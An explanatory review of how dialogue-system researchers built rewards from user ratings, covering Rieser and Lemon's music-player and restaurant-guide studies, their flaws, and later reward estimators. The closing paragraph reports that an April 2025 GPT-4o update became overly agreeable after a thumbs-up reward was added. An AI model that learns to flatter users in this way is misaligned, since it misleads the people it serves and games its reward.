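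Changing the reward can also change the policy when strategies score almost the same, as ELVIS's ways of reading and summarising did. The different policy may then reflect noise in the data as much as a difference between the rewards.

It is unclear whether NJFun's reward led it to prefer an open greeting. NJFun differed from ELVIS in its reward, but also in its recogniser, its task and its freedom to switch to a more restrictive style after a misunderstanding. Under those conditions, a reward fitted to user satisfaction might also have favoured the open greeting. The 311 training calls had both completion scores and survey answers, so the researchers could have tested this by calculating a policy from each and comparing the two. They published only the policy based on completion and left a learned reward function for future work.

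## Did later systems that used fitted satisfaction formulas do better?

Between 2008 and 2011, Verena Rieser and Oliver Lemon used fitted satisfaction formulas as rewards for a music player and a restaurant guide. People who tried the music player rated the learned policy clearly higher than the version it was compared with. Callers to the restaurant guide completed more tasks with the learned policy but did not rate it higher.

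The music player was for use in cars. Rieser and Lemon gave the first results in *Learning Effective Multimodal Dialogue Strategies from Wizard-of-Oz data* (2008) and a fuller account in *Learning and Evaluation of Dialogue Strategies for New Applications* (2011).

### A formula from conversations with hidden operators

ELVIS learned from calls to a working system, but Rieser and Lemon had none, so they began with a Wizard-of-Oz study. Six "wizards" helped 21 German speakers find songs while the users drove in a simulator. To imitate recognition errors, software deleted some of the words in 40% of the users' utterances before the wizard saw them. The wizards could read results aloud or show them on a screen.

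They often showed too much. One user asked for the song "Layla" and got a list of 142 versions. Users said that too much information distracted them from driving. But they also preferred short dialogues, and the system could shorten a list only by asking more questions.

The rating to predict was *task ease*, the average of two answers about how easy the task was and how easily the user found the information. This avoids adding up nine answers on different subjects, as the ELVIS researchers did. Stepwise regression gave

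$$\text{TaskEase} = -20.2\,\text{length} + 11.8\,\text{completion} + 8.7\,\text{multimodal score}$$

Length is the number of turns, and the multimodal score is the average of four other survey answers, mostly about the mix of speech and screen. The formula accounted for only 14% of the variation in task ease, while Walker's 2000 formula accounted for 39% of the variation in satisfaction.

A simulated user cannot fill in a survey, so Rieser and Lemon also fitted functions that predict the multimodal score from the number of items presented. For speech, the predicted score falls linearly as the number of items increases. For the screen, the function is a quadratic that peaks at 14.8 items, so it can represent a preference for medium-length lists.

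The papers list the rewards the curves produced for several example dialogues. The last value is reconstructed from the dialogue's total because the printed term seems to be missing some digits.

| What the system presents | Predicted multimodal score |
|---|---|
| One item, aloud | 4.3 |
| Two items, aloud | 3.4 |
| 10 items, on the screen | 6.6 |
| 14 items, on the screen | 7.2 |
| 175 items, on the screen | about −760 |

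Users in the study could answer only from 1 to 5, so no real person could have given a list a score of −760. The formula could produce that score because a quadratic falls faster the further it gets from its peak, and this one had no lower limit at 1. Multiplied by 8.7, the score for showing 175 songs lowered the reward by about 6,600 points. An extra turn subtracted 20.2 points, and completing the task added 118.

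The reward's weighting of turns against task completion is doubtful too. The weights appear to be standardised regression weights multiplied by 100, but the reward subtracted 20.2 points for every turn, not for every standard deviation in the number of turns. The formulas that Rieser and Lemon later fitted to the finished system support this reading. A regression in ordinary units reproduces the average rating when applied to the average measures, but one of theirs gives 3.80 + .49 × 5.32 − .36 × 5.07 = 4.58, while the average rating was 5.51. If the weights are standardised, the reward's trade-off of about six turns for a completed task does not come from the users' ratings.

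### Twenty thousand simulated dialogues

The policy learned from about 20,000 dialogues with a simulated user, roughly 90 times as many as Walker had from real callers. The simulated user had a target song. At each turn it added a detail, repeated one, answered yes or no, or changed to another detail, with probabilities estimated from the Wizard-of-Oz study. The simulation assumed that the system misunderstood 30% of utterances.

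Simulation let the algorithm try combinations that no wizard had used, which ELVIS's fixed set of recorded calls did not allow. But the simulated user's behaviour came from only 177 recorded replies, and running more simulated dialogues added no information about people. The simulated user also could not be satisfied or annoyed. It would accept a list of 175 songs, so only the fitted reward could penalise such a list.

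Rieser and Lemon built a baseline that imitated the average wizard. It read out the matches if there were three or fewer and showed longer lists on the screen, a rule that predicted the wizards' choice between speech and screen about 94% of the time. They found no pattern in when the wizards presented results, so the baseline presented them 48% of the time and otherwise followed hand-written rules.

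This is a more demanding comparison than ELVIS's random mixture of strategies, because the choice between speech and screen came from people trying to help. But the timing was still close to random, and the baseline did not limit the length of a list.

The learned policy kept asking questions until the results were few enough to present. When one person typed "play me some blues", it asked for an artist instead of showing all 175 matches. The person named an album, saw 10 songs, clicked on one and gave ratings of 6 and 7 out of 7. Another person asked the baseline for a blues song and got the full list of 175. When that person narrowed the search to 13 songs, the baseline didn't list them. The person had to ask what was available, and gave ratings of 1s and 2s.

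| Average per dialogue | Baseline, simulated | Learned, simulated | Baseline, real users | Learned, real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | 8.4 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 5.1 |
| Items on screen | 61.4 | 11.2 | 52.2 | 8.7 |
| Items read aloud | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Reward | −1,741 | 44 | −628 | 38 |

Rieser and Lemon report that the learned policy earned almost 18 times more reward than the baseline with real users. That figure matches the 666-point difference between the two rewards divided by the learned policy's reward of 38. It is not an ordinary ratio of the two rewards, because the baseline's was negative.

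Long lists account for nearly all of that difference. The learned policy saved .79 turns, worth only 16 points, and almost everyone completed the task with either version, so about 97% of the gap must come from the curves for presenting items. A designer who knew that the screen curve peaked near 15 could have written a rule never to show more than about 15 items. Rieser and Lemon did not test such a rule, so it is unclear how much the learned choice of questions and confirmations added.

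The baseline also did worse in simulation than with real people. Real people often gave the most specific detail first, which shortened their dialogues, while the simulated user mostly supplied what the system asked for. The learned policy's simulated and real results did not differ significantly.

### What real users thought

Seventeen people each did 12 tasks, alternating between the two versions, for a total of 204 dialogues. They typed their requests in English and had to count objects in a driving simulation at the same time.

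| Rating | Baseline | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Task ease | 4.78 | 5.51 |
| Timing of results | 4.42 | 5.36 |
| Speech and screen together | 4.57 | 5.32 |
| Spoken results | 4.94 | 5.55 |
| Would use in future | 3.86 | 4.68 |

All five differences were significant (p < .001). Task ease rose by about .44 standard deviations, a little below the range estimated for ELVIS, but the evidence is much better because the same people used both versions in the same period. Women clearly preferred the learned policy, while men's ratings differed less. Neither version made people better at the counting task.

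The papers also report that task ease rose by 49%, but this compares the learned policy with the original wizards, who had different users, a different language and deliberately damaged input. Compared with the baseline, the average rose by 15%.

Rieser and Lemon used typing instead of speech recognition so that recognition errors would not affect the ratings. The result therefore supports the learned way of presenting songs, but it does not show how well the whole system would have worked by voice in a car.

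### Did the formula survive the change of system?

ELVIS's researchers never published a formula refitted to callers of the learned version. Rieser and Lemon took up the question of refitting in *Automatic Learning and Evaluation of User-Centered Objective Functions for Dialogue System Optimisation* (2008), and their 2011 article gives detailed figures. They refitted the task-ease formula separately to the ratings of each version in the user test.

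| Data | Length | Multimodal score | Completion | Adjusted R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard-of-Oz study | −.20 | .09 | .12 | .12 |
| Users of the baseline | −.34 | .54 | – | .55 |
| Users of the learned policy | −.36 | .49 | – | .48 |

As before, longer dialogues went with lower ratings and better presentation with higher ones. But the weight on presentation was more than five times as large in the user test, and completion dropped out because nearly everyone succeeded. The two formulas from the user test agreed almost perfectly with each other (R-squared = .98) but much less well with the original formula (.22).

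Rieser and Lemon then measured how far predicted ratings fell from actual ones. A formula fitted to users of the learned policy predicted ratings of the baseline with a typical error of 1.23 points, and one fitted to users of the baseline predicted ratings of the learned policy with an error of 1.03. These errors mean that each formula explained about half the variation in the other version's ratings. This is good evidence that the relationship can hold when the policy changes, at least when the same people rate both versions. However, part of the accuracy comes from using some survey answers to predict another on the same form.

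The researchers did not test the original formula in the same way. They cross-validated it within the Wizard-of-Oz data, where its typical error was .82 points, but did not report how well it predicted the ratings in the user test. The error looks small mainly because the Wizard-of-Oz ratings varied little, with a standard deviation of about .70, judging by the normalised figures in the 2008 paper. Always guessing the average rating might therefore have been slightly more accurate.

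The error analysis also showed that the original formula predicted poorly for short dialogues, because most of the Wizard-of-Oz dialogues had more than 14 turns. The learned policy's dialogues averaged about five turns, so learning had moved the system into the range where the formula was least reliable.

Rieser and Lemon conclude that a formula from Wizard-of-Oz data is a valid first estimate of users' preferences, and that one fitted to the real system is more reliable. The higher ratings support using the Wizard-of-Oz formula for a large, obvious choice, such as whether to show a driver nine songs or fifty, but provide little support for using its weights to settle finer trade-offs.

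### A formula that favoured saying everything

Their next problem was how to describe search results aloud. A restaurant guide can summarise all the matches, compare a few, recommend one, or do several of these in turn. Rieser and Lemon (2009), in *Natural Language Generation as Planning Under Uncertainty for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, fitted a formula to 512 ratings by 16 people who had listened to such descriptions without taking part in the dialogue:

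$$\text{score} = .775\,\text{attributes} - .301\,\text{sentences}$$

An attribute is a fact such as price or food quality. The formula accounted for 34% of the variation. Rieser and Lemon solved it for the best description and found that it was always to summarise, compare and recommend. At the average lengths in the data, these three parts score about 1.1, 0.8 and 0.8, so adding another part always raises the total. The formula also scores summaries highest, although the listeners had rated them lowest.

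In a second set of ratings, listeners' approval dropped at six attributes, so Rieser and Lemon made the simulated user more likely to quit after hearing more than seven. They also set rewards by hand: 100 points if the user did what the system intended, such as choosing a restaurant, and −100 if the user quit. These outweighed the fitted part of the reward, which gives only about 7 points for nine attributes. The learned policy beat seven fixed policies in simulation, but the researchers had also chosen the simulated user's probabilities by hand.

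Rieser, Lemon and Liu (2010), in *Optimising Information Presentation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, replaced the listeners with people taking part in dialogues. Two wizards held 213 dialogues with 18 users, and regression on the users' ratings gave

$$\text{reward} = -1.2\,\text{matches} + .121\,\text{reaction} - 1.43\,\text{sentences}$$

with an R-squared of .26. *Matches* is the number of restaurants still under discussion. The researchers again set the values of *reaction* by hand, at 100 for choosing a restaurant, 0 for adding a requirement and −100 for anything else. Regression then decided how much those values counted. Policies trained on this reward beat an imitation of the best-rated wizard behaviour in five of six simulated settings.

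### More completed tasks, no better ratings

In *Adaptive Information Presentation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Rieser, Keizer and colleagues (2011) put the learned policy into a telephone guide to Cambridge and tested it with 131 people. The original guide always recommended a single place. The new one could summarise the options first and chose how many attributes to mention. Callers heard a restricted form of the learned policy. Hand-written rules barred comparisons and made every description end with a recommendation, because the rest of the system could not handle anything else.

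| Measure | Original guide (601 calls) | With learned policy (235 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Offered a suitable place | 58.4% | 68.1% |
| Also gave all the details requested | 34.8% | 43.0% |
| Caller reported finding everything | 64.6% | 57.9% |
| "The system understood me well" (1–6) | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| "The phrasing was good" (1–6) | 4.10 | 4.03 |

The first two gains were significant, but none of the falls in the last three rows were. But the figures combine callers recruited locally with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Local callers completed more tasks with either version, and they made 45% of the calls to the new guide but 33% of those to the original. Comparing the versions within each group and then averaging reduces the gains to about 7.6 and 6.6 percentage points. The first gain is still significant at the usual threshold (p is about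 .04), but the second is not (p is about .08), even if every call is treated as independent.

Here an objective measure of success rose but ratings did not, as with NJFun, even though this reward came from a formula fitted to ratings. In ELVIS's test, ratings had risen while most measures of the calls got no better. Rieser and colleagues suggest that the longer descriptions may have made it harder for callers to tell that they had succeeded. Speech recognition also got more than half the words wrong, so the guide may often have given a long answer to a misheard request. The formula could not have reflected how annoying that would be, because it was fitted to Wizard-of-Oz data, in which human wizards interpreted the speech.

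Local callers even rated the voice significantly lower with the learned policy (3.91 against 4.23), although both versions used the same synthesiser. ELVIS's researchers had seen a similar effect in 1997.

### Why researchers chose other rewards

Many later researchers went back to a simple reward. Su, Gašić and Young (2018), in *Reward estimation for dialogue policy optimisation*, describe the usual approach as a small penalty per turn and a large bonus for success. In their own training with simulated users, the penalty was one point and the bonus was 20. Such a reward requires no survey, and because a simulated user's goal is known, a simulator can calculate the reward automatically thousands of times. Rieser and Lemon had objected that the ratio of penalty to bonus in such rewards has no empirical basis.

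The hand-set reward had avoided the problem of estimating task success, but the problem returned with real users because the system no longer knew what they wanted. Su and colleagues note that a PARADISE formula does not solve it, since the formula needs an estimate of task completion. Asking users is also unreliable. Paid participants forget parts of their task or worry that a negative answer will affect their pay, and ordinary users may decline to answer or be too polite to complain. One remedy was to train only on dialogues in which the participant's report agreed with the objective check, but this discarded the other dialogues. Su and colleagues instead trained a neural network to predict success from the course of the dialogue. They also developed a method that learns from users' feedback and asks for it only when the answer would be informative.

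Other researchers kept satisfaction as the goal but replaced the regression. In *On the Applicability of a User Satisfaction-based Reward for Dialogue Policy Learning*, Ultes, Miehle and Minker objected that PARADISE needs users to fill in questionnaires and assumes linear relationships. They instead used *interaction quality*, a score from 1 to 5 that experts assign to each turn of a recorded dialogue. They trained a non-linear classifier to predict these scores from the system's logs. The agent lost one point per turn and gained 20 if the predicted quality at the end was at least 4.

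In simulated calls to a bus information service, this agent completed 56% of tasks, compared with 45% for an agent rewarded for success, though the difference was not significant. Its average final interaction quality was 2.0, compared with 1.5 for the other agent. Both scores are poor, and both came from the classifier that supplied the reward. *Interaction quality* is also rated by experts who did not make the calls, although Ultes and colleagues cite evidence that the experts' scores correlate highly with users' own.

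These estimators can transfer to new domains better than the ELVIS weights probably would have. *Improving Interaction Quality Estimation with BiLSTMs* (2020) describes a neural network that was trained on bus dialogues and provided a useful reward in five other domains. It used only general information about the interaction and did not need to know the task. *Is the User Enjoying the Conversation?* (2021) moved further from hand-chosen measures by testing reward estimators that used only the words of the dialogue.

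### Predicted ratings and language models

Developers of today's language-model assistants commonly train them with a *reward model*, a neural network fitted to people's judgements of responses. Like the ELVIS formula, it is built from a limited number of human ratings and then scores as many new examples as training requires. The judgements are often choices between two responses instead of survey totals, and the network's input is the whole text instead of a few measures of a call.

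The agent's freedom has changed even more. ELVIS could only choose among prompts its designers had written, but a language model composes its own replies and can learn to flatter. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because the updated model was too agreeable. The company later said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believed had helped weaken the main reward signal that had been keeping such behaviour in check.
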